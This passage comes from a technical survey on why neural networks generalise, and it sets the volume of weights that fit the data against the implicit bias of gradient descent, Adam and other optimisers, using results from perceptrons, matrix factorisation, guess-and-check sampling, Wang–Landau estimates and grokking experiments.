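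Zambon and colleagues first set α to 1.8, just below the point where gradient descent stops finding solutions, though solutions exist up to about 2.65. Separate runs of gradient descent found solutions with a cosine similarity of about 0.6, and the straight lines between them crossed loss barriers. At low temperature, the sampler stayed close to its starting point. To test whether the solutions were connected, they started two samplers from different solutions and added a ratchet, a penalty that applies whenever the two move further apart than their closest distance so far. The samplers met without making any training errors on the way, so winding paths can connect solutions even when the straight line between them crosses a barrier.

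They then pulled five gradient-descent solutions together by replicated training. The resulting centres had lower loss than the original solutions and a similarity to one another of about 0.90. Barriers still separated the centres, but they were lower than those between the original solutions. Near the limit of what gradient descent can fit, the low-loss region therefore has a compact but uneven middle, with gradient-descent solutions on spikes that extend from it.

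With many more weights than examples, at α = 0.2, the sampler moved freely, and the barriers on straight lines between solutions vanished at the lowest temperatures. A replica calculation for very large networks at α = 0.1 gave the same dependence on margin as in the negative perceptron. Two solutions of zero margin always have a barrier between them, but the barrier shrinks and disappears as both margins rise. A solution with a high enough margin connects directly to typical ones, so the solution set is again star-shaped.

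Zambon and colleagues repeated the numerical work near the fitting limit with about 820 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. The spikes remained, but the middle was broader, with a similarity of about 0.84 between centres, and the barriers were more irregular. These results concern training loss and connectivity, so they do not show that the central solutions classify new photographs better than those on the spikes.

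### How far the models resemble practice

Some features of the theory carry over to more realistic networks. Baldassi and colleagues found similar dense regions in networks with one hidden layer and binary weights, and their numerical results on deeper networks were consistent with this finding. The sampling study extends part of the theory to continuous weights and real images. But the most precise results, including the proofs of isolation, depend on random inputs and binary weights.

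The binary perceptron also lacks the bias towards simple functions that the volume view relies on, because each of its weight vectors computes a different function. Isolated solutions can therefore dominate the binary perceptron without dominating an image classifier. They still dominate the random-feature model, which has spare weights, so spare weights alone do not guarantee that typical solutions generalise. But that model has fixed features and binary trainable weights, and a deep network with continuous weights in every layer may behave differently.

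## The view that the training procedure picks the good weights

In the random-feature model with binary weights, most solutions generalise poorly, yet practical algorithms find good ones. The choice of algorithm clearly matters there, and some researchers think it matters just as much for neural networks in general. Because bad minima exist, weights that fit the training data may still generalise poorly. Training follows a path from its starting point rather than drawing fitting weights at random. A training procedure's *implicit bias* is its tendency to reach some fitting weights rather than others without an explicit rule favouring them. If this view is right, changing the path should change how well the resulting weights generalise, even when the network and the data stay the same.

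### Gradient descent and the largest margin

The clearest example of implicit bias concerns a linear classifier, that is, a perceptron with continuous weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, consider training data that some w classifies perfectly. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, a typical loss is

L(w) = Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ w · xᵢ)

No finite w brings this loss to zero. Once every example is on the right side of the boundary, lengthening w always lowers the loss, so the weights grow for ever. Only the direction of w affects the classifications. As *GD's Implicit Bias on Separable Data* points out, w could approach zero loss by growing without turning at all. Gradient descent nevertheless turns w towards the direction with the largest margin, which here means the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest example. The reason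 is as follows:

1. Each example pulls w towards yᵢxᵢ with a strength of exp(−yᵢ w · xᵢ).
2. As w grows, the exponents spread apart, and the examples nearest the boundary supply almost all of the pull.
3. The direction of w therefore approaches a positive combination of those nearest examples, and the starting weights become negligible.
4. Being such a combination, with all other examples further away, is exactly the condition that defines the largest-margin solution.

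Two examples in the paper's illustration, (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), are both labelled +1. The weights (4, 0) classify both correctly, with outputs of 2 and 6, but the margin is only 0.5. The first example affects the next training step e⁴, or about 55, times as strongly as the second, so that step raises the second weight almost three times as much as the first weight. As training continues, the weight vector turns towards (1, 1), where the margin is 1.41.

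The full theorem states that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ w · xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The final direction does not depend on the starting weights, or on the step length if it is small enough. Squared loss is different. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so any part of the starting weights at right angles to all of them never changes. Under the exponential loss that part also remains, but the rest of w outgrows it.

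The turning is very slow, because the error in the direction shrinks as 1/ln t after t steps. Halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why networks can improve after their training error reaches zero. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 400 and 4,000, its training error fell from 0.07 per cent to zero and its error on held-out images fell from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent. The loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights raise the probability the network assigns to its remaining wrong answers. The held-out error fell only slightly, so the late growth of the margin explains little of how well this network generalises.

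### Other optimisers and deeper networks

A different algorithm can reach a different solution from the same data. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose there is one training example, (3, 1), labelled +1, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (3, 1), while Adam moves them equally, in the direction (1, 1). Both solutions fit the example, but the one from gradient descent classifies the input (1, −2) as +1 and the one from Adam classifies it as −1.

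Part of the theory extends to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by z multiplies the output by a fixed power of z, such as ReLU networks without biases. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, recount Lyu and Li's result that any direction gradient descent converges to in such a network satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. Solutions that are only locally optimal can also satisfy these conditions, so the margin need not be the largest possible.

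For smooth networks of this kind, Gronich and Vardi show that gradient descent favours a large margin relative to the length of the weight vector, while Adam favours one relative to the largest single weight. Muon, a newer optimiser, favours a large margin relative to the most that any layer can stretch a vector. These results assume that the direction of the weights converges, and those for Adam and Muon also require a learning rate that shrinks quickly. However, Gronich and Vardi's *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that with a constant learning rate, no fixed norm defines a margin that Adam always favours in linear networks with more than two layers, and the final direction can depend on the starting weights.

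None of these theorems bounds the test error. Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) prove such a bound in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, for networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs by a constant factor. The labels follow a linear rule with a margin, and SGD trains only the hidden layer, one example at a time. Examples that the network classifies correctly by a wide enough margin have zero loss and cause no update. Brutzkus and colleagues show that SGD fits all the training data after at most M updates, where M does not depend on the number of hidden units.

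The starting weights and at most M examples therefore determine the final network. The remaining examples act as a test set, which the network classifies perfectly. With n examples, the test error is at most about (8M/n) ln(n/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. If M is 100 and n is a million, that is about 1.5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Sufficiently wide networks of this kind have bad minima, so SGD provably avoids them here. The proof covers only data that a linear classifier could classify correctly.

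### Starting SGD in a bad place

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested how far SGD's bias extends by changing only the starting point. They built a bad one in three steps:

1. Make several copies of each training image, and blank out a random selection of pixels in each copy.
2. Give every copy a random label.
3. Train a network on these copies with plain SGD, starting from ordinary random weights, until it fits the random labels.

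They then trained the networks on the original images with correct labels. Unlike poisoned networks, these networks finished training on correct labels alone. The experiments used four image networks that were standard at the time (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet). With plain SGD, nearly all the networks fitted the correct labels perfectly from either start, but the bad start lowered test accuracy by up to 40 percentage points.

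Liu and colleagues also tried three common additions to SGD. Weight decay penalises long weight vectors, data augmentation trains on randomly cropped and flipped images, and momentum carries part of each step over into the next. The test accuracies for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
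| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With weight decay and data augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Weight decay and data augmentation together undid almost all the harm. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit preferences for simpler networks matter more than researchers had thought, because these preferences guide the search even when it is far from a solution. Momentum does not fit this explanation well, because it nearly closed the gap on its own without changing the loss to favour simpler networks. At the setting Liu and colleagues used, momentum can make steps in a steady direction up to ten times longer, and they acknowledge that very large learning rates might also help SGD escape.

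Plain SGD failed because it stopped at the nearest weights that fit the training data. From the bad start, it moved the ResNet18 weights by about 0.2 times their final length, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. The good and bad solutions were about equally far from the original random weights (0.95 and 0.88), so this distance did not distinguish them. The networks trained from the bad start were also easier to fool with adversarial examples.

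The experiment counts against the idea that fitting the data is enough, since the same network fitted the same images with very different results. It also means that plain SGD's usual success depends partly on its usual random start. The starting point eventually stops mattering in the linear theorem, but it mattered a great deal in these deep networks.

### A case where random draws provably fail

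If gradient descent is needed for good generalisation, there should be networks where weights that fit the training data typically generalise poorly, but gradient descent still finds ones that generalise well. Experiments with image classifiers had given conflicting results on this. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that such a case exists in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, and that the opposite can also happen in the same model.

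The task is to recover a hidden matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, given that it has low rank. In a matrix of rank one, all the rows are multiples of a single row. If the first row is (1, 2) and the second row begins with 3, the missing entry must be 6. Without the restriction on rank, any number would fit. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries and serves as a training example. The network's estimate of the matrix is a product of d weight matrices, W_d ⋯ W₂W₁, sometimes with an activation function between them, where d is the depth. The width is the number of hidden units in each layer. The test loss uses only weighted sums whose coefficients are orthogonal to those of every training measurement.

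The theorem on width concerns guess and check with a fixed limit on the training loss. It requires an activation function with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh or none at all. The weights are independent draws from a symmetric distribution, scaled in the usual way so that outputs keep their size as the network widens. As the width grows, the chance that fitting weights have low test loss approaches the chance for a single draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference is at most a constant divided by the square root of the width. The proof has three main steps:

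1. Each entry of the product adds up contributions from many hidden units, so in a very wide network the entries behave like independent Gaussian variables.
2. Weighted sums of such entries are independent of one another when their weights are at right angles.
3. The training loss depends only on the training sums and the test loss only on the others, so fitting the data reveals nothing about the test loss.

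In the two-by-two example, a very wide network produces a fourth entry unrelated to the three known ones. A network with a single hidden unit can produce only rank-one matrices, so its fourth entry must be 6.

Gradient descent does much better. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for two-layer networks without an activation function, trained from very small random weights. If the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix (the restricted isometry property), the theorem guarantees low test loss with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. The small initial weights matter because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights, which makes early growth exponential. A direction with a pull of strength 1 grows 1,100-fold in the time that one with a pull of 0.1 doubles. The product of the two layers' weight matrices is therefore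 close to low rank early in training.

Depth has the opposite effect on guess and check. The theorem on depth assumes a hidden matrix of rank one and size one, no activation function, the restricted isometry property, and Gaussian weights rescaled so that their product has size one. Under these assumptions, the probability that weights that fit the training data have a test loss above a constant multiple of the limit on training loss is at most another constant divided by the depth.

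The proof relies on random matrices stretching some directions more than others, and on these differences multiplying across layers. If every layer stretched one direction twice as much as another, ten layers would stretch it 1,024 times as much. A long product is therefore almost always close to rank one. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two, so the measurements preserve its size. A product that is close to rank one and matches the measurements must therefore be close to the hidden matrix. Products that are not close to rank one become rarer with depth, while the chance of fitting the data does not vanish, so these products also become rare among the draws that fit.

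Alexander and colleagues tested both theorems on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements. Each trial of guess and check used 100 million draws in the tests of width and a billion in the tests of depth. At depth two, guess and check's test loss rose with width until it did no better than a draw that ignored the data, while gradient descent did well at every width. At width five, guess and check improved as the depth rose to ten, and its results approached those of gradient descent. Guess and check showed the same trends in leaky ReLU networks, which the theorems do not cover, though gradient descent did less well there. When the hidden matrix had rank two, gradient descent did worse in deeper networks because its bias was too strong and it settled on matrices of too low a rank.

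The theorem on width keeps the limit on training loss fixed as the network widens, so it leaves open whether a stricter limit would let guess and check generalise at any given width.

### The reply from the volume view

Supporters of the volume view can answer that matrix factorisation is a special model, and Pakman and colleagues list these theorems among results for simplified cases. If large volume results from simplicity bias, random draws should fail where that bias is missing, as in very wide factorisations, which give low-rank matrices no extra volume. Width need not have this effect in other models. The proof also measures test loss only in directions at right angles to the training data, whereas a new photograph usually resembles some of the training photographs, and even a random network tends to give similar inputs similar outputs. Mingard and colleagues assumed infinite width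 in their Gaussian-process calculation, yet their random draws generalised well on handwritten digits.

In another reply, Scherlis and Belrose propose that the starting distribution keeps the sampling fair between basins and the optimiser keeps it fair within each one. A random start lands in each basin with a probability equal to the basin's volume, so basins are sampled by volume before the first training step. On this view, the bad starts of Liu and colleagues are not a counterexample, because they did not come from the usual distribution.

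This argument is weaker than it looks. Scherlis and Belrose define a basin as all the weights from which training flows to a given low-loss region, so for any training method without randomness, the chance of reaching a region equals the volume of its basin by definition. The volume view also requires regions with more fitting volume to have larger basins. Wide matrix factorisation seems to be an exception, since gradient descent reaches good weights from almost every small random start even though those weights make up little of the fitting volume.

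Even the tests of width don't quite compare the two methods on equal terms, because gradient descent started from weights about a thousandth of the usual size, while guess and check drew weights of the usual size. If guess and check had drawn equally small weights, they would almost never have fit the data, but the few that did would mostly have been close to the smallest-norm weights that fit, which tend to produce low-rank matrices in this model. Some of gradient descent's apparent preference for good weights may therefore come from its small starting weights.

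## Do randomly drawn weights that fit the data generalise?

Matrix factorisation is a simplified model, so theorems about it don't show how well random draws would perform in an image classifier. Researchers have tested this by running guess and check on a few real images and comparing the results with those of gradient descent.

### Guess and check on a few images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess and check on LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and used training sets of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

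The sets were so small because guess and check takes too many draws to fit larger ones. Random labelling gets all n images of two classes right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in 4.3 billion for 32 images. With ten classes, the probability for 30 images is one in 10³⁰. A real network's odds differ from these, but they also fall very quickly as images are added.

A network of this size can fit so few images without generalising. Chiang and colleagues found weights that classified every training image correctly but misclassified 10,000 test images. Still, the randomly drawn weights that fit the training data generalised much better than linear classifiers and about as well as weights trained with SGD.

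That last comparison depends on how Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that classifies the data correctly lowers its loss without changing its answers, so they first rescaled every layer to a standard length. They then compared random draws with SGD only among networks with similar loss after rescaling. In slides about the work, they state that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most random draws have a high rescaled loss. The volume hypothesis, though, is about most of the weights that fit the data, and low-loss draws are a minority of those.

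For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free searches. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes near the best weights found so far. Both found weights that generalised about as well as those found by SGD. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not directly support the volume hypothesis. Like SGD, these searches follow a path, so they may also be more likely to reach some fitting weights than others.

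The result depends on the architecture. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, report that random draws still perform well when squared loss replaces cross-entropy, but not when the architecture is built to have no preference for simple functions. They conclude that the loss function is not the source of the effect, and that the title of Chiang and colleagues' paper is therefore slightly misleading.

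### Starting weights that held gradient descent back

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced most of the apparent tie between SGD and random draws to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the same distribution they used for the random draws. Weights this large give very large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is already close to zero and SGD almost stops.

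The logistic loss on one example is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the output for the correct class minus the output for the wrong one. The gradient of this loss with respect to z has magnitude 1/(1 + eᶻ), which is 0.475 at z = 0.1 and 0.000045 at z = 10, about 10,000 times smaller. The standard way to avoid such large outputs at the start of training is Kaiming initialisation, which scales each layer's starting weights to keep outputs moderate in size.

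In a ReLU network without biases, dividing all the weights in one layer by five divides the output by five but leaves every classification the same. Doing this in five layers divides the output by 3,125. Although this greatly affects SGD, it doesn't affect guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the training data, so that method needs no correction for scale.

Peleg and Hein generated 2,000 fitting networks with each method, using 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. The average test accuracies were:

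| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random draws | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD with proper initialisation | 96.3% |

The properly initialised networks made fewer than a quarter as many test errors as the random draws. Most weights that fit the training data therefore do not generalise as well as those SGD finds, at least with 16 images. The random draws, made without an optimiser, still did far better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

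Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random draws that already fitted the training images. SGD improved the test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks were about as good as those trained from ordinary random weights. In contrast, when Liu and colleagues started plain SGD from weights trained on random labels, it stayed near that harmful starting point. SGD seems to move away easily from typical weights that fit the data but not from weights trained on random labels, although the two experiments also used very different networks and amounts of data.

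### The effects of width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. They used LeNet, a dense network and a small residual network (in which connections skip layers), with up to 32 images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. For each training-set size, they collected 100 networks per method that fit the data, and repeated this with four different sets of images.

In all these settings, networks trained with SGD were more accurate when they were wider. The accuracy of random draws hardly changed with width, apart from a slight rise among the narrowest versions of LeNet on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random draw fits the data did not change with width. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which reached larger margins in wider networks.

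Chiang and colleagues had reported that random draws also improve with width. Peleg and Hein show that this result depends on how the networks' outputs are rescaled. Chiang and colleagues divided a network's output by the length of each layer's weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A layer that copies its inputs, with weights of 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, has a length of 2 with four units and 10 with 100 units. The rescaling therefore shrinks the wider layer's output more, although neither layer stretches its inputs. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, estimated from the data, accuracy within a loss group fell with width. They base their own conclusions on average accuracy over all fitting networks, which needs no rescaling.

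In deeper networks, by contrast, random draws that fit the data always generalised worse, and draws were less likely to fit the data at all. Networks trained with SGD generalised worse or the same as depth increased. Because the two methods responded similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

These trends do not match the matrix factorisation theorems, in which guess and check generalised worse as width increased and better as depth increased. The theorems are therefore a poor guide to how width and depth affect generalisation in image classifiers.

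### The Wang–Landau algorithm

Nearly all the weights that guess and check draws fail to fit the training data. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, avoids this problem by estimating how many weight vectors give each combination of training and test accuracy. Let A and Q be the numbers of training and test examples that a network classifies correctly. The density of states g(A, Q) is the number of weight vectors that give these two scores. If each of the network's N weights is +1 or −1, the values of g sum to 2ᴺ.

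In the three-weight perceptron, with two training patterns and two unseen ones, four of the eight weight vectors get one of each right, so g(1, 1) = 4. The other four are split evenly among (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), with one vector at each. Of the two vectors that fit the training data (A = 2), one is right on both unseen patterns and the other is wrong on both.

If g were known, a random walk could visit each weight vector with probability proportional to 1/g(A, Q). It would then spend equal time at every combination of scores, however rare. The algorithm has to build up its estimate of g while it walks. Pakman and colleagues set out the steps:

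1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every combination. Start an empty histogram of visits and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new scores A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the flip with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise return to the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g at the current combination by f, and add a visit to the histogram there.
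5. Repeat until the histogram is nearly flat, for instance until the least visited combination has at least 80 per cent of the average number of visits. Then empty the histogram, replace f by its square root and carry on.
6. Stop when f is very close to 1.

The fourth step makes the walk less likely to return to a place each time it visits. A large f gives a crude estimate quickly, and smaller values refine it. In the perceptron example, once the estimate is correct, the walk always accepts a move from (1, 1) to (2, 2) but accepts the reverse move only one time in four. It then spends a fifth of its time at each of the five combinations, whereas independent random draws would land on (1, 1) half the time.

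The result gives only the ratios between values of g, but these are enough to find where g peaks. For weights that fit every training example, the value of Q at the peak is the most probable test score of a randomly drawn set.

Networks with continuous weights need a different version, which treats the weights as the positions of particles in a molecular simulation. It estimates S, the logarithm of the volume, at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. As the simulation runs, it adds a small bump to S at the current combination. The slope of S acts as a force that pushes the weights towards combinations they have visited less. Computing this force requires the gradient of test accuracy, so the method replaces the count of correct answers with a smooth approximation. Using the test data is legitimate because the method is meant to map weight space, not to train a network.

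### High-volume weights in larger networks

The molecular method can handle much larger networks and training sets than guess and check. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to networks with up to a million weights, on arithmetic, tabular data, image recognition and language modelling. At each level of training loss, they found the test accuracy or test loss that occupied the greatest volume of weight space, and compared it with the results of ordinary training.

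At low training loss, the highest-volume weights usually generalised at least as well as those found by SGD and similar methods. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage, since entropy is the logarithm of volume. Peleg and Hein found the opposite, that training reaches weights that generalise better than typical ones with the same loss.

In the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yang and colleagues describe the advantage of random draws over training as more pronounced in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the tasks it disappears once the network is wide enough. This fits with Peleg and Hein's results. Although the two studies start from opposite positions, in both of them training improves relative to random draws as networks become wider.

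Yang and colleagues compare networks at equal training loss, which raises a similar difficulty to Chiang and colleagues' loss groups. Cross-entropy loss depends on the scale of a network's outputs as well as on how well it separates the classes. Two networks with the same loss can therefore have quite different margins, and a difference in their test accuracy may partly reflect the size of their weights. The comparison therefore differs slightly from drawing from all the weights with zero training error.

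### When fitting comes long before generalising

In a few tasks, networks fit the training data early but generalise only much later, which researchers call grokking. It lets them compare, within a single training run, weights that fit the data but generalise poorly with weights that fit and generalise well. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied grokking with the molecular method. Their group overlaps with that of Yang and colleagues.

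A transformer with one layer was trained to compute x + y, x² + y and x³ + xy² + y modulo 67, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 67. Half of the 4,489 possible pairs of x and y were used for training. The optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. On the first two tasks, the network reached almost perfect training accuracy while its test accuracy was still low, and generalised after much more training, but it never learned the third task.

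In both learnable tasks, the highest-volume weights at low training loss generalised much better than AdamW's weights at the same loss, until AdamW caught up. The difference was largest for x² + y. In the third task, the highest-volume weights did not generalise. A few regions reached a test accuracy of about 20 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for guessing, but most of the volume lay elsewhere. Large volume helps only when the architecture favours the true function, as the simplicity-bias account predicts.

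Earlier work had described grokking as a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water, in which training has to cross a barrier of small volume between separate regions of memorising and generalising weights. Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier. At low training loss, volume rose steadily with test accuracy. They compare grokking to the formation of glass, in which a liquid cools too quickly, freezes in a disordered state and then settles very slowly. In their view, AdamW lowers the loss too quickly for the weights to spread out. The weights then move slowly because gradients become tiny at low loss.

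The map reduces several hundred thousand weights to two scores, so networks with similar scores may have very different weights. A smooth path on the map therefore need not be smooth in weight space. The map is good evidence that there is no shortage of volume between weights that memorise and weights that generalise, but other kinds of barrier could still slow training.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the addition task with the length of the weight vector fixed at 30, which is known to suppress grokking. AdamW then stayed close to the highest-volume weights throughout training and fell only slightly short of them. They interpret this as a sign that slow training keeps the network near the typical weights. But fixing the length also removes differences in the overall size of the weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the original gap came from poor exploration and how much from size.

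Large weights do not in themselves prevent a network from generalising. Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser, WanD, that uses the Wang–Landau estimate for the training loss and no test data. On the addition task, a network trained with WanD generalised after about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as with AdamW, and almost as soon as it fitted the training data. Its weight vector grew to a length of about 175. WanD is sensitive to its settings and unstable near the end of training, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on arithmetic.

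### Does the gap close with more data?

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and found that weights trained with SGD generalised better than typical weights that fit the data. Yang and colleagues used far more examples and found that typical weights generalised as well as SGD's or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement, so they studied sizes in between.

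The guarantee for guess and check gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It implies that typical weights that fit the training data generalise once there are enough examples, provided a smaller network can compute the true function. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the guarantee to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights and to training data with some wrong labels. Its bound on test error is proportional to wdWD/n, where n is the number of examples, w and d are the width and depth of the smaller network, and W and D are those of the full one. With w = 8, d = 2, W = 64 and D = 3, wdWD is 3,072 even before the constants and logarithms, so the bound is uninformative for training sets of a few hundred images.

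Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights were all +1 or −1. The base network had one convolutional layer, two dense layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper network had an extra convolutional layer, and a wider one had twice as many hidden units. Each training set had 30, 300 or 600 images, split equally among ten classes, from either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

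To make the Wang–Landau walk manageable, they restricted it to weight settings with at most five training errors and to a ten-percentage-point range of test accuracy. They divided this range into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each and occasionally let neighbouring walks exchange weight settings. Each proposal flipped three to nine weights. The longest run took 645 hours. They chose the range after locating the peak of the density by trial and error, so the method would miss a higher peak outside it.

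For comparison, the same networks were also trained with BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous copy of each weight, uses only the copy's sign to compute the output, and applies gradient steps to the copy. Training used Adam with either the full training set at every step (full-batch gradient descent, GD) or small batches (SGD). The table gives each method's test accuracy and the error of random draws divided by that method's error.

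| Data | Examples | Network | Random draws | GD | SGD | Error ratio, GD | Error ratio, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | Base | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| MNIST | 30 | Deeper | 29.5% | 55.2% | 46.2% | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| MNIST | 30 | Wider | 30.9% | 59.5% | 58.0% | 1.71 | 1.65 |
| MNIST | 300 | Base | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 1.99 | 1.54 |
| MNIST | 300 | Deeper | 70.5% | 78.8% | 77.0% | 1.39 | 1.28 |
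| MNIST | 300 | Wider | 68.7% | 84.1% | 83.6% | 1.97 | 1.91 |
| MNIST | 600 | Base | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 2.17 | 1.37 |
| MNIST | 600 | Deeper | 72.9% | 85.5% | 80.0% | 1.87 | 1.36 |
| MNIST | 600 | Wider | 77.1% | 89.0% | 87.3% | 2.08 | 1.80 |
| Fashion | 30 | Base | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Fashion | 30 | Deeper | 32.4% | 53.6% | 49.9% | 1.46 | 1.35 |
| Fashion | 30 | Wider | 33.4% | 61.2% | 59.0% | 1.72 | 1.62 |
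| Fashion | 300 | Base | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| Fashion | 300 | Deeper | 61.5% | 72.8% | 67.6% | 1.42 | 1.19 |
| Fashion | 300 | Wider | 62.0% | 77.5% | 76.9% | 1.69 | 1.65 |
| Fashion | 600 | Base | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| Fashion | 600 | Deeper | 65.6% | 71.0% | 72.4% | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Fashion | 600 | Wider | 68.1% | 79.6% | 79.8% | 1.56 | 1.58 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data increase. For every network, the advantage in percentage points is smaller at 600 examples than at 30. For the base network on MNIST, GD's lead falls from 30.2 points to 13.5. In four of the twelve comparisons, however, the lead grows again between 300 and 600 examples.

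A lead in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach perfect accuracy. If one method always made twice as many errors as the other, its deficit would fall from 40 points to 5 as the better method's error fell from 40 per cent to 5. The ratio of the errors avoids this problem and gives a less uniform result. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls for every network and both training methods, so random draws do catch up. On MNIST the ratio of random-draw error to GD error rises for all three networks, from 1.73 to 2.17 for the base network.

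Against SGD, the base network's ratio on MNIST falls from 1.62 with 30 examples to 1.37 with 600. A weak SGD result explains much of this fall. SGD was about 3 points less accurate than GD with 30 examples and almost 7 points less accurate with 600. Its accuracy also varied by about 4 points from run to run, compared with half a point for GD. GD is the fairer measure of what gradient training can add because it trained the network better, and its relative advantage on MNIST grew.

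More data also narrowed the peak in the density for every network and both datasets. With 600 examples, almost all the fitting weights of the base MNIST network have a test error close to 25 per cent. The volume hypothesis therefore holds for this network if low test error means below 30 per cent, but not if it means below 20 per cent. The trained weights, with an error of 11.5 per cent, belong to a tiny part of the volume.

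Differences in training-set size may explain why the earlier studies disagree, but this is unproven. Peleg and Hein used two classes and continuous weights, while Pakman and colleagues used ten classes and binary weights. Yang and colleagues compared networks at equal loss and did not vary the amount of data within a task. Random draws were still behind by 5 to 14 points at 600 examples. No study has followed one network from training-set sizes where trained weights generalise better to sizes where typical weights do as well.

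### What this means for the competing views

The volume view is right that much of generalisation doesn't require gradient descent. Weights chosen only because they fit 600 training images give 75 per cent accuracy on ten classes. This accuracy comes from the architecture and the data, which is evidence against attributing all of generalisation to the training procedure.

But the stronger claim, that training does well simply because it finds typical fitting weights, fails in the experiments with little data. Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues, find that gradient methods reach rare weights that generalise much better than typical ones. In the grokking study, training also reached rare weights that generalise much worse, at least for a time. The training procedure can therefore help or hurt, depending on the task, the optimiser and the amount of data.

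The evidence for the dense-cluster view is indirect. The view predicts good weights that are rare but easy for algorithms to find, and the larger margins of SGD in Peleg and Hein's experiments fit the idea that clusters have high-margin solutions at their core. But these studies sorted weights by loss and accuracy, and did not count the other solutions around each one. The same observations would follow if gradient descent favoured large margins for the reasons in the linear theory, whether or not those weights were in a cluster.

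### Why isolated solutions are no contradiction

Typical solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated, but this does not mean that random draws from a binary network generalise badly, because isolation describes the distance between solutions rather than their answers on new data. When the teacher is the only solution left, for instance, it is completely isolated yet makes no errors. The density of states g(A, Q) counts isolated and clustered weights alike.

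With fewer examples, isolated solutions of the perceptron do generalise less well than clustered ones, but this may not hold for image networks, which have far more redundancy. When a perceptron's inputs are random values of +1 or −1, every weight affects every sum. The base network of Pakman and colleagues, however, has no biases, and MNIST digits usually have black corners. If one corner is black in all the training images, the six image features that the network computes there are always zero. The 384 weights connecting those features to the 64 hidden units can then take any of 2³⁸⁴ combinations without changing the network's answer on any training image, so every solution has other solutions one flip away.

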